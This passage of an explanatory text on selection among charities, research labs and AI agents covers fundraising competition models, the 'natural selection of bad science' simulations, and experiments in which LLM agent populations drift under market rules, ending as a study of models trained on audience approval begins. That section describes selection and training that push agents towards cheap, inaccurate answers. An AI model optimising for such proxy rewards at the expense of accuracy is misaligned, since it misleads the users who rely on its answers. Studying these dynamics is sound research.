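With r = 2 and I = 4 (counting donors in thousands), the expression in square brackets becomes (q + 1/q)/4, which is the cost of quality divided by the informed gifts it could win. This ratio reaches its minimum, 0.5, at q = 1. A quality between 0 and 1 costs more relative to the gifts it could win than a quality of 1 does, and is less likely to win them, so a charity chooses either zero or at least 1. The probability that it chooses zero is therefore 0.5^(1/(n−1)). The highest quality worth choosing is 3.73, which costs as much as all the informed gifts.

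The table adds 6,000 uninformed donors and shows what happens as the setup cost falls. Setup costs are in thousands of units of money.

| Setup cost | Charities | Chance that a charity offers zero quality | Chance that all of them do | Average quality of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 2 | 50% | 25% | 2.03 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 84% | 42% | 1.51 |
| 0.011 | 10 | 93% | 46% | 1.39 |

When the number of charities rises from two to ten, the average number offering any quality falls from 1 to 0.74. Each of the ten has little chance of being the best, so spending on quality is usually wasted. Krasteva and Yildirim show that cheaper entry leaves all donors worse off, whether or not they are informed.

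In this example, selection favours the mission because informed donors always give to the best charity. A Price equation would therefore show money moving towards quality. Yet the average charity gets worse as entry becomes cheaper, because competition discourages investment. An evaluator who checked only whether good charities received more money would miss this decline.

More informed donors would raise quality, although uninformed donors are also necessary in the model because their gifts cover the setup costs. Too few people become informed because each one weighs the cost of research against the value of a better-placed gift and ignores the higher quality that other donors would get. Krasteva and Yildirim also find, surprisingly, that making information more expensive can increase the number of informed donors if setup costs are low enough. In that case information is worth more when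 more people have it, so a larger number of informed donors can make the higher cost worth paying. This equilibrium looks fragile, because if a few donors stopped doing research, information would be worth less than it cost and others would stop too. The result is therefore a weak argument for making charity ratings harder to obtain.

One objection is that real charities care about quality. In an extension, Krasteva and Yildirim multiply a charity's net revenue by φ(q), a positive number that rises with quality, so that money spent on a better programme counts for more. The condition for random choice becomes

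F(q)^(n−1) · φ(q)·(I·g(q) − q) + (1 − F(q)^(n−1)) · φ(q)·(−q) = 0

Every term contains φ(q), so it cancels and F(q) is unchanged. Good intentions don't change the probability of zero quality either, because free entry still drives expected net revenue to zero, and multiplying zero by a larger number still gives zero.

That conclusion depends on how the charity values quality. Suppose instead that directors value quality enough for its own sake to bear half its cost, whether or not they win the informed donors. Their effective cost is then halved, and the chance of zero quality falls to 25% with two charities, 71% with five and 86% with ten. Commitment to the mission now helps, though cheap entry still undermines it. Funders would want to know whether a charity has kept up its standards in years when doing so brought in no money.

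The evidence suggests that few donors are informed. Krasteva and Yildirim cite a survey of 4,000 Americans with incomes above $80,000, in which 85% said they cared about charities' performance, but only 35% researched at least one donation a year. Lohse and Scharf review experiments on the same question in *Inter-Charity Competition and Efficiency*. Donors respond to simple ratings from watchdogs. But in a laboratory experiment by Metzger and Günther, only a minority wanted to buy information about charities' effectiveness or administrative costs, and information about effectiveness had no detectable effect on the average gift. In a trial by Karlan and Wood, scientific evidence that a charity worked didn't raise the average gift either, though past donors' responses varied with how they had given before.

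Even well-informed donors may fail to reward the best charity. Suppose a new kitchen would cost $100,000 to open but would then make meals at half Northside's cost per meal. A donor who moves $1,000 to it buys no meals unless enough others move too to cover the opening cost, while the same $1,000 at Northside feeds people now. A firm with the same costs could cut its prices and attract all the customers at once. Lohse and Scharf describe research by Perroni and colleagues in which this problem protects inefficient charities and encourages others to avoid fixed costs, even when paying them would make the work cheaper. Selection for efficiency is therefore likely to be weaker among charities than among firms.

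### Whether appeals raise giving or shift it

How much harm competition does depends heavily on where an appeal's money comes from. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm tracked donations for 20 weeks after disaster appeals. According to Lohse and Scharf, people gave more to both disaster relief and other causes straight after an appeal, but gave less later. Gayle and Harrison (2026), in *Competition and Nonprofit's Strategic Responses*, summarize the same study as finding that total donations rose, and that rival charities gained at first and then lost about as much. On this evidence, the appeals raised giving to disaster relief and changed when people gave to other charities, but did not reduce the total those charities received.

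Disasters are a favourable case, because news coverage creates sympathy that a routine letter can't. Laboratory results are less encouraging. In several experiments that Lohse and Scharf describe, a promotional video or an offer to match donations moved money to one charity without raising the total. In another, by Filiz-Ozbay and Uler, a rebate for giving to one charity raised the total, and rivals lost money only when donors saw their work as a substitute. Results outside the laboratory also vary. Extra letters from one charity reduced gifts to others only in the short term. Matching offers on a crowdfunding site didn't reduce gifts to other projects, but an online campaign on a social network took substantial amounts from rivals. Lohse and Scharf conclude that most losses to rivals are small and fade quickly.

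Americans have given about 2% of national income to charity for decades, despite much better fundraising methods, which is hard to explain on this view. Individual appeals may raise giving for a few months but cancel out over many years, or other changes may have offset their effects. Studies that last a few weeks or months can't distinguish between these explanations.

Gayle and Harrison used tax returns from 47,889 American nonprofits between 1989 and 2003 to estimate where donations come from. They modelled each donor as choosing among the nonprofits in a local area or giving to none of them. A 10% increase in a nonprofit's fundraising raised its donations by about 8%. In most sectors, 73–81% of the extra money came from outside the nonprofits studied, 13–16% from rivals in the same sector, and 5–13% from rivals in other sectors. So a food bank's appeals may take money from a local theatre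 as well as from other food banks.

The largest of these figures requires careful interpretation because "outside" included gifts to religious organizations as well as money that people would have kept. The figure also depends on how much potential giving Gayle and Harrison assume in each area, since a larger amount leaves more for an appeal to attract. They report similar results with other assumptions about this amount.

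They then used the model to simulate removing one nonprofit from each market. When an educational nonprofit was removed, the others in that sector spent about 13% more on fundraising on average, but total fundraising spending fell. By the same logic, a newcomer would cause most existing nonprofits to fundraise less while total fundraising rose, because each nonprofit's appeals work less well when its rivals are also appealing. This agrees with Rose-Ackerman's concern about total fundraising, but not with the fixed-pool version of Aldashev and Verdier's model, in which each charity fundraises more as rivals arrive. However, these results come from simulated entry and exit, not from observing charities that opened or closed.

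### How much fundraising is excessive

Gayle (2024), in *Do Nonprofits Engage in Excessive Fundraising?*, asked how far actual fundraising differs from the level best for charities and donors together. A charity ignores two effects of its appeals on others. They tell donors about a cause they may be glad to support, and they take money from rivals, which is called *donor-stealing*. Gayle estimated both effects from the tax returns of 4,715 nonprofits between 2008 and 2018, then calculated how much each nonprofit would spend on fundraising if a planner took them into account.

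Where two or more nonprofits in the sample shared a postal code, 27–31% of their fundraising spending was excessive each year, averaging 29%. Where there was only one, it spent about 21% too little, because it had no rivals to take donors from and ignored the value its appeals had for donors. In their earlier data, Gayle and Harrison found that nonprofits spent 27% more on fundraising than they would have if all those in a market had set their fundraising together. This is one argument for united fund drives.

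Fundraising can be this excessive even if most of the money it raises is new, because a charity will keep making appeals until spending another dollar on them brings in only one more dollar. If 25 cents of that dollar comes from rivals, the field spends a dollar to gain 75 cents. Earlier appeals may still have been well worth their cost.

The two studies use almost the same model, so their estimates are not fully independent. The model assumes that one nonprofit's appeals always take some donations from every rival, and the data determine only how much. Neither study could therefore have found the temporary gains for other causes that followed disaster appeals. Gayle also had to assume a limit on how much people in each postal code might give, and set it at 2.5 times the highest total observed there. Gayle calls this multiple arbitrary, but using 1.5 or 5 instead mostly did not change the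 direction of the main estimates of donor behaviour. Postal codes are also a rough guide to competition, since a museum may raise money across a whole city and an aid agency across the country.

The excess is 29% of fundraising spending, which is a much smaller share of donations. In Gayle's whole sample, the average nonprofit received about $11.3 million a year in donations and reported spending about $253,000 on fundraising, or 2.2% of donations. If the proportion is similar where nonprofits compete, the excess is less than one cent of each dollar given. Other studies that Gayle cites put average fundraising costs at 15–18% of donations, which would make the excess four or five cents. Nonprofits may also under-report these costs. Both estimates are far below the waste that free entry would eventually produce in Rose-Ackerman's model.

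The estimates confirm that the fundraising ratio is a poor guide to whether spending is excessive. Among the nonprofits whose spending was excessive by Gayle's measure, about 73% spent less than 10% of their donations on fundraising. Charity Navigator, a rating organization, gives its lowest rating for fundraising efficiency to a food bank that spends more than 20%, so most of the excess spenders would have avoided that rating by a wide margin. A low ratio can mean that a charity raises money cheaply by taking it from neighbouring charities.

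Government policy can make competition more or less intense. In *Competing for Donations*, Muñoz-Sobrado (2023) studied tax deductions for gifts, which increase the money available to charities and so the reward for advertising. In the simple example of charities dividing their time, the amount of money available made no difference to fundraising. Muñoz-Sobrado notes that Aldashev and Verdier's model has a similar property, but assumes instead that charities advertise to inform donors, and so advertise more when there is more to win. Muñoz-Sobrado also estimates that charities in the sample spent about 40% of their 2014 budgets on things other than providing services directly, though this includes administration and so is not an estimate of waste.

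When Muñoz-Sobrado accounts for competition among charities, the estimated best tax deduction falls by about ten cents for every dollar deducted. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but a government will set tax relief too high if it counts every extra dollar donated as a gain for the mission when charities spend part of that dollar competing with one another.

The study also found that charities with higher Charity Navigator scores had larger shares of donations, and that the most aggressive fundraisers were in the middle of the quality range. This fits the experiments in which donors respond to simple ratings. It is weaker evidence that donors reward mission output, because rating organizations have often relied on cost ratios.

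## Simulating selection among organizations

The economic models of fundraising describe managers who choose the option with the highest payoff. Selection can change a field even when nobody chooses this way, but its effects are hard to work out on paper when organizations differ, close at different times and copy one another imperfectly. A computer simulation can instead apply the same few rules to a population of organizations many thousands of times and record what happens.

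The best-known simulation of this kind, *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), models 100 research labs with the same nominal mission of finding out which hypotheses are true. No lab cheats or changes its methods to get ahead. The labs compete on the number of papers they publish, because new labs tend to copy the methods of labs that have published a lot.

### One cycle of the model

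Each lab has three traits. *Power*, W, is the probability that the lab gets a positive result when a hypothesis is true. *Effort*, e, is the rigour of its methods, on a scale from 1 to 100. Its *replication rate* is the share of its investigations that retest published findings. At the start, every lab has a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The program then repeats this cycle:

1. Each lab starts an investigation with probability h = 1 − 0.2·log10(e). Careful work takes longer, so a lab with an effort of 75 starts one in 62% of cycles and a lab with an effort of 1 starts one every time.
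2. The lab chooses a hypothesis. A new hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, which is called the base rate.
3. The lab tests it. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W. A false one also gives a positive result with probability α = W/(1 + (1 − W)e), the false-positive rate.
4. The lab publishes. A positive result on a new hypothesis earns one point, and journals reject negative ones. They accept replications whatever the outcome, for half a point.
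5. An old lab closes. The program picks ten labs at random and removes the oldest.
6. A new lab opens. The program again picks ten labs at random, and the new lab inherits the traits of the one with the most points. Each trait that is free to evolve has a 1% chance of changing slightly, typically by about one unit in the case of effort.

The formula for α expresses a trade-off between detecting true hypotheses and rejecting false ones. A lab that declares every hypothesis true detects all the true ones (W = 1) but also accepts all the false ones (α = 1). Effort lets a lab reject more false hypotheses while keeping its power high. A false result earns as many points as a true one unless another lab retests it.

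### What low effort buys

With power at 0.8, α is 0.8/(1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.05 for a lab with an effort of 75, and 0.8/(1 + 0.2 × 15) = 0.20 for a lab with an effort of 15. The table shows what these two labs, and a third with the minimum effort, would each publish over 1,000 cycles if they tested only new hypotheses.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 625 | 765 | 1,000 |
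| True results published | 50 | 61 | 80 |
| False results published | 28 | 138 | 600 |
| Total published | 78 | 199 | 680 |
| False share | 36% | 69% | 88% |

The lab with an effort of 15 publishes about 2.5 times as much as the one with an effort of 75. If new labs copied existing ones in proportion to how much they published, a field split evenly between the two kinds would be 72% low-effort after one generation.

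The low-effort lab also publishes more true results, 61 against 50. If mission output means the number of true findings per lab, selection is raising it. But selection is lowering reliability, because most of the low-effort lab's papers are false. Which measure matters more depends on how much harm a false finding does. If each one cancels a tenth of the value of a true finding, the two labs contribute about the same, and if it cancels more, the careful lab contributes more. A hospital that adopts a useless treatment probably loses far more than a tenth of what a true finding is worth. A drug company that can cheaply retest a long list of leads might reasonably prefer the low-effort lab.

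### A million cycles

Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the model for a million cycles and averaged 50 runs. When they held effort constant and let power evolve, power rose until labs got a positive result from every hypothesis they tested. With a 10% base rate, nine in ten of those results are false. They considered this case unrealistic, because no real lab could get away with confirming everything. Universities and journals can check some aspects of power, such as sample size, but have more trouble spotting false positives. So Smaldino and McElreath next held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve. Effort fell, and a larger share of published results were false.

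They then introduced replication on terms that should have favoured careful labs. A lab gained a tenth of a point if another lab confirmed its finding and lost 100 points, 100 times the value of the finding, if the replication failed. Labs began by spending 1% of their investigations on replication, and this rate could evolve. Effort still collapsed, and fixing the replication rate as high as 50% slowed the decline but did not stop it.

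To understand why, Smaldino and McElreath compared careful labs (effort 75) with low-effort ones (effort 15) in a simpler model without evolution. With enough replication, the careful labs could score higher on average, but the highest scores went to a few low-effort labs that had no failed replications. These top scores matter because new labs copy the best of ten. Suppose a careful lab always scores 8, while a careless one has a 30% chance of scoring 20 and otherwise scores −100. The careless labs average −64, yet a founder who looks at five of each and copies the best will copy a careless one 83% of the time. A funder that backs only the top few applicants creates a similar incentive, because it rewards luck and risk as well as quality.

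The penalty was also rare. Labs choose what to retest from the latest million published results. Even if 100 labs spend half their investigations on replication, they can run at most 5,000 retests during an average lab's life of 100 cycles. If they choose at random from a full literature, a paper has at most about a 1 in 200 chance of being retested while the lab that wrote it still exists. The result is therefore good evidence that a severe penalty fails when detection is rare, but weak evidence against penalties that a regulator can apply reliably.

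Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of selection in real science. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite repeated advice to increase statistical power. The pattern fits a system that rewards quick, small studies, but researchers could have ignored the advice for some other reason. Methods also stayed poor over the period, whereas in the simulation they get worse.

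### A coding error and an accidental control

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model in another programming language. The programmer worked from the written description and did not look at the original code until the new version was finished. Most results matched, some to within 1%. The exception was the run in which the replication rate could evolve. In the original, the rate rose slowly from 1% to about 8%. In the new version, it rose sharply to nearly 100% after about 730,000 cycles and then fell.

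The cause was an error in the original code. Whenever a lab decided whether to replicate, the program used the starting rate of 1% instead of the lab's own rate. New labs could inherit a higher rate, but it didn't affect how often they replicated.

The corrected result makes sense given the rewards. A lab with an effort of 75 gets a positive result from only 12.5% of new hypotheses, but can publish every replication for half a point. Effort slows the lab down without making replications easier to publish, so selection favours quick, careless ones. As effort falls, a larger share of new hypotheses give positive results. Below an effort of about 3.6, more than half do, and new research again earns more points than replication (ignoring the points labs gain or lose when others retest their work).

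Smaldino and McElreath's conclusion stood because the ability to replicate didn't prevent effort from collapsing in either version. The corrected run took more than a million cycles, but its false-positive rate again reached about 0.67, the value the formula gives for minimum effort. The correction did change the explanation. Kohrt and colleagues point out that effort initially falls because replication rises, not despite it. They also corrected a misprint in the simpler comparison, where the 2016 paper gave the two efforts as 0.75 and 0.15.

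The error also shows that a trait can rise in a simulation without being selected for. Smaldino and McElreath had explained the rise from 1% to 8% as weak selection for replication, but selection can't favour a trait that has no effect. Kohrt and colleagues traced the rise to the fact that the rate could increase freely but could not go below zero. The arithmetic supports this. Over a million cycles, a line of labs undergoes about 100 random changes of about 0.01 each, which would typically move an unrestricted rate by about 0.1 in either direction. With a floor at zero, the average ends near 0.08, almost exactly what the original run produced.

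The broken run thus served as an accidental *neutral control*, a run with copying and variation but with survival left to chance. Researchers who simulate evolving organisms often run one deliberately. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011), the program runs normally and records every birth and death. It then runs again with births and deaths at the same moments, but picks at random which organisms reproduce and which die. Any trend that appears in both runs can be explained without selection.

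A control can also show how large an effect must be to count as evidence. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a test in which a program shuffled population changes at random among simulated species. Species with scores of 10 to 50 on a measure of success were almost as common in the shuffled version as in the original, so only scores above 50 were good evidence of adaptation. Other studies with the same program had used an arbitrary cut-off of 10.

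Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how far effort would drift without selection in the bad-science model. About 100 random changes of one unit each would typically move effort in a line of labs about ten units from its starting value of 75. Chance alone therefore can't explain why effort, averaged over 50 runs, fell to near the minimum.

### When effort helps a lab publish

In the bad-science model, effort has no influence on which hypotheses a lab tests. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2021, changed this assumption. In their version, a lab that makes more effort also finds better hypotheses, because it reads more widely or develops a theory that rules out weak ideas. The probability that a new hypothesis is true becomes

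P(T) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1))/e

where b₀ is the probability at minimum effort and b₁ is the limit it approaches as effort rises. In their main example, these are 1% and 25%.

They also changed the false-positive formula. As in the original model, selection pushes labs towards the techniques that give the most positive results. When those techniques reach their maximum, the false-positive rate is

α = (1 + (θ − 1)e)/(θ(1 + (θ − 1)(e − 1)))

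where 1/θ is the lowest rate that the field's methods allow. The table uses θ = 25, so that the lowest possible rate is 4%. It assumes that labs detect every true hypothesis and that effort slows them as much as in the original model.

| Effort | Chance that a hypothesis is true | False-positive rate | Papers per 1,000 cycles | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1,000 | 99% |
| 2 | 13% | 7.8% | 186 | 34% |
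| 7 | 22% | 4.7% | 210 | 14% |
| 50 | 25% | 4.1% | 182 | 11% |

A lab with an effort of 2 can publish more by working harder, because more of its hypotheses will be true. Beyond an effort of about 7, the delay reduces publications by more than the better hypotheses increase them. If traits change in small steps, selection will hold labs near that level. But if effort starts below about 1.7, labs publish more by reducing it further, and selection takes them to the minimum. The same rules therefore have two stable outcomes, and a field's starting point determines which it reaches. When Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100 labs, effort rose and false positives fell almost to the lowest possible rate, without any replication.

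Effort still collapsed when labs had easy access to good hypotheses. Every hypothesis then had a 25% chance of being true regardless of effort, so labs no longer lost good hypotheses by cutting corners.

Smaldino and McElreath expected their conclusion to hold if either negative results were harder to publish or lower effort increased a lab's output. Stewart and Plotkin's model meets both conditions, yet careful labs can survive in it. The result reverses because the model assumes that effort helps a lab find something publishable and that effort keeps reducing false positives even when techniques are at their maximum. In Smaldino and McElreath's formula, the false-positive rate α equals 1 whenever W equals 1, however careful the lab is. When Stewart and Plotkin restored that feature but still let labs improve their hypotheses through effort, bad science returned. They consider the feature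 a flaw, since in real fields a diligent lab can always reject some false hypotheses.

The good outcome could be upset by a lab that made the minimum effort, which in the table publishes nearly five times as much as a lab with an effort of 7. Labs don't evolve towards the minimum because copying changes effort only slightly and labs at the levels in between publish less. But a newcomer that started at the minimum would outcompete every other lab, unless journals became suspicious of a lab that confirmed everything it tested. Stewart and Plotkin warn that low-effort publication is probably a stable outcome in every field.

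They found that replication can help when effort improves hypotheses. In one set of runs, effort collapsed without replication but recovered when labs devoted 10% of their investigations to replication and results that failed to replicate carried a penalty of 100. Later work, including *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, has used the 2016 model to test changes in funding rules.

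For a charity, the equivalent of Stewart and Plotkin's assumption would be that careful work on the mission also brings in money. A meals charity that visits its clients might learn which of them would otherwise go hungry, and informed donors might then give more. If donors can't see the difference, the visits only use up time that a rival spends on appeals.

### Changing judges and copying success

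Both models of labs keep the rules for rewarding work fixed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets reviewers adapt as well. Authors choose between research designed to get accepted and exploratory research, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick check of superficial signs. In each group, the more rewarding choice spreads. Low-effort papers designed for acceptance increase reviewers' workload, which makes quick checks more attractive, and quick checks make such papers more likely to be accepted.

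Suppose exploratory research is rewarded more than writing for acceptance as long as fewer than 60% of reviews are quick checks, and careful review is rewarded more than quick checking as long as fewer than 40% of authors write for acceptance. A field below both thresholds will move towards exploration and careful review, and a field above both will move the other way. If it is above only one, the outcome depends on where it starts and on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. Liu and colleagues conclude that temporary support can have a permanent effect if it moves a field across the boundary between these two outcomes, while the effects of a partial reform that falls short will fade. They measure scientific value separately from the rewards, so the model can represent a field that is doing well by its own standards while discovering less. Their numbers are illustrative and do not come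 from any real conference. The mechanism could also apply to foundations, if a large number of polished applications leaves staff with less time to investigate each one.

Organizations also copy rivals that look successful, whether or not they are. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) examined this in 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings. Each simulated scientist collects data and fits a small neural network to it as a "theory". Scientists can see a theory's perceived success, which is how well it fits the data collected so far. Only the researchers can see its actual success, which is how well it predicts the rest of the simulated world.

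The simulated scientists overestimated their theories even in runs where they never learned from one another, so copying did not cause the overestimate. Strongly preferring theories that looked successful made it larger. This preference had almost no effect on the average theory's actual success, but it improved the worst theories and weakened the best, because everyone converged on similar ideas. That trade-off might suit a field that mainly needs to avoid disasters, such as one that runs children's homes, but it would not suit a field that needs one working vaccine.

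Louis and Dubova then used a program to search for the settings that maximized perceived success. The settings it found beat 81% of random ones on perceived success but only 32% on actual success. Influence in these communities was about as unequal as citations are in several real sciences, though Louis and Dubova acknowledge that citations can become unequal for many other reasons.

### Simulating charities

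The bad-science model appears to have no counterpart for charities. *Nonprofit Collaboration and the Resurrection of Market Failure* (Witesman and Heiss, 2016) described simulation as virtually nonexistent in research on nonprofit management. Its model has 16 players, each with five objectives and one resource, who meet in pairs and either trade objectives or share resources. When players who cared about the total benefit had to drop one objective to collaborate, they fulfilled 96% of common, high-value objectives but only 61% of common, low-value ones. Trading fulfilled 93% of the former and nearly 100% of the latter. Pressure to collaborate could therefore cause charities to abandon less valued causes. But no player shuts down or copies another, so the model doesn't include selection.

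*Competition with a Common Purpose* (2026) is closer to the subject of mission drift. It models two charities that each value their own mission output and, to some degree, their rival's. The first charity maximizes q₁ + ρq₂ − C, where q₁ is its own output, q₂ is its rival's, C is the cost of its fundraising, and ρ runs from 0 to 1. At ρ = 1, it values both outputs equally. The model can predict how a charity that cares about the whole mission would raise money, but because the same two charities are always present, it can't show whether charities with a high ρ would survive against rivals with a low one.

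A designer could adapt the cycle of the lab model to answer that question for the meals charities:

| Part of the model | Research labs | Meals charities |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited trait | Effort | Share of spending that goes on meals |
| Cost of the trait | Fewer investigations | Fewer appeals |
| What brings success | Publications | Donations |
| Mission output | True results, and the share of results that are true | Meals per dollar for people who would otherwise go without |
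| Closure | The oldest of ten labs | A charity that has run out of money |
| Copying | The highest scorer of ten labs | Founders imitate a charity that has grown |

Based on the economic models, a simulation could vary the number of informed donors, whether appeals bring in new money, and the cost of starting a charity. It also matters whether founders copy only the largest charity or copy others in proportion to their size. The designer should first try cases with known answers. If every donor can see meals per dollar and gives accordingly, money should move to Northside. If donors give at random, no trait should spread consistently. A program that fails either test probably contains an error.

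### A checklist for reading a simulation

- What did the designer put in by assumption? In the bad-science model, this includes the rule that effort slows a lab down, the rejection of negative results and the copying of the top scorer of ten. The advantage of low effort in a single cycle follows directly from the formulas, so it is not a discovery.
- What emerged when the program ran? The collapse of effort despite the 100-point penalty did, as did the temporary boom in replication that Kohrt and colleagues found. Nobody could have read either result directly from the rules.
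- Did anyone run a neutral control? Smaldino and McElreath did not report one. The arithmetic for random changes rules out chance as the explanation for the fall in effort, but accounts for nearly all of the original rise in replication.
- Did the designer measure mission output separately from the reward, and in more than one way? A count of true findings and the share of findings that are true give opposite verdicts on the low-effort lab.
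- Which single change of assumption reverses the result? For the labs, it is letting effort improve the choice of hypotheses. A funder should check whether that assumption holds in the field concerned before relying on either model.
- Has anyone rebuilt the program from its written description? Kohrt and colleagues doubted that a simple review of the code would have caught the error they found.

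## Testing selection in populations of AI agents

The bad-science model represents each lab as a few numbers, and its designer has to specify how a lab's traits affect one another. Researchers can now run similar experiments on AI agents that do actual tasks. These agents use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. How an agent's traits are related depends on the language model, so researchers can measure the relationship instead of assuming it. They can also copy agents easily and run the same population many times under different rules.

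Suppose a company runs 20 agents that answer customers' questions, and after a month their answers are less accurate. One possible cause is selection, if the company shut down the agents that cost most to run and replaced them with copies of cheaper ones. A developer may also have trained the underlying model on the answers customers liked best, which would change every agent that uses the model. Or each agent may have read its own results and rewritten its instructions. All three can happen at once, but they have different remedies.

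| Process | What changes | How to detect it | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among agents | Which agents are running, and how many copies of each | Keep every agent's model and instructions fixed, and see whether the average still moves | The rule for closing and copying agents |
| Training on competitive success | The model | Give the old and new models the same instructions and tasks | The examples or scores used in training |
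| Self-revision | An agent's own instructions | Compare saved versions of the instructions | What agents may rewrite, and who reviews it |

In the Price equation, internal change includes training, self-revision and any difference between an agent and its copy. To tell these apart, an operator needs to record each agent's parent, instructions and model version. If the model version is not recorded, an unannounced model update could look like drift across the whole population.

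### Two markets for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) isolated selection from the other two processes. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which its developer, Anthropic, promises not to alter. The agents differed only in their prompts.

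Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it produced. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it and picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation", and the replacement agent used the new version.

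In a neutral control without money, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly picked agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
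| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In both markets, the average agent lost a little over 200 units in the first round and at that rate would have gone bankrupt in the fifth. To stay in business indefinitely, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market or use at most 100 tokens per answer in the token market. Agents in the accuracy market passed that level. In the token market, the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end, so token use would probably have kept falling in a longer run.

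No agent intended this. The agents didn't know the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no feedback or memory. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rule either. Some of its rewrites happened to ask for written working and others for an immediate answer, and the payment rule determined which ones the program copied. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator". The agents were like Alchian's travellers, who end up on the road with petrol without knowing where the petrol is.

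Accuracy in the neutral control rose by 29 percentage points although nothing rewarded it. The rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but ten runs can easily miss a real effect. The rewriting model may tend to produce longer, more careful prompts even without selection. If so, comparing the first and last rounds overstates the effect of selection in the accuracy market and understates it in the token market. Compared with the control's final round, the fines raised accuracy by 27 points instead of 57, and the token charges lowered it by 57 points instead of 27. But the control replaced agents nearly three times as fast as the accuracy market did, which gave any such tendency more chances to build up, so the true effect of the fines is probably between 27 and 57 points.

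Three of the four changes in the markets differed significantly from the control. The rise in token use in the accuracy market did not, so selection may not have caused it.

An earlier experiment, by Vallinder and Hughes in 2024, had no such control. Agents played a game in which they could give each other resources. After each of ten generations, the higher-scoring half survived and advised newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those using GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those using Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that a bias in how strategies changed between generations could have produced these trends without selection. Their agents also knew the rules of the game, so they could plan for it.

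### Correlated traits

The token market did not penalize accuracy. Accuracy fell because it and token use are *correlated traits*, so selecting on one also changes the other. An agent that writes out each step of a multiplication uses more tokens and gets the answer right more often. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral control, so the markets didn't create it.

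The Price equation shows how this works. Let *x* be an agent's token use, *z* its accuracy and *w* its growth factor, which here reflects how long it survives and how many copies the program makes of it. Suppose each extra token lowers *w* by a fixed amount *b* and accuracy makes no difference, so that w = a − bx. The selection term for accuracy is then

Cov(w, z)/W = −b · Cov(x, z)/W

This is negative whenever the more accurate agents use more tokens, even though accuracy has no effect on *w*.

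The same thing could happen to the meals charities. Suppose a city gives its grants to the charities with the lowest administrative costs. Visiting clients to find out who would otherwise go hungry counts as administration, so charities that skip the visits win more grants. More of the city's meals then go to people who would have eaten anyway, even though no official wanted this and no charity changed its policy.

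Correlations can also help the mission. If careful charities also had the lowest costs, rewarding low costs would spread careful work. A funder needs to know which traits accompany the one it plans to reward. An operator of AI agents can learn this in advance by running a neutral population and recording how its traits vary together. Pilgrim and colleagues could have predicted the fall in accuracy from their control. They chose arithmetic because other researchers had already shown that written reasoning improves performance on it. They expect many correlations to be harder to anticipate, and an operator can check only the traits it thinks to measure.

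Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that both fined errors and charged for tokens, but their averages allow a rough calculation. By the end, a typical agent from the accuracy market used 443 tokens and got 6% of its answers wrong, compared with 160 tokens and 90% for one from the token market. Per answer, the careful agent would spend 283 units more on tokens but make 0.84 fewer errors, so it would earn more than the careless one if each error cost more than about 337 units. A fine of 500 would be enough if buyers checked every answer. If they checked only half, the expected fine would be 250, and selection would favour the careless agent. (The payment per answer would also have to rise, because at 100 units both agents would go bankrupt.) Buyers who check answers have the same effect as informed donors, and a small number of them may not be enough.

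The token market also reduced the variety of agents. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral control, where an average of 6.7 of the 20 original lines survived. If the operator of such a market later decided to reward accuracy, it would have to start from variants of a single prompt. Accuracy might still recover, because rewriting can add back an instruction to show the working, but Pilgrim and colleagues did not test this.

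The experiment shows that selection can produce a result nobody intended, but not how often this happens. It used one model and one type of problem, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. The agents never traded or communicated. Buyers in the token market paid full price for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, which few real customers would do for arithmetic they could check. The result is more relevant to markets where buyers can't judge the quality of the work or don't bother to.

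### Training on an audience's approval

The agents in the arithmetic markets kept the same underlying model throughout, but in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions for each subject. Another language model played twenty people with different personalities, who said what they thought of the versions and chose one.

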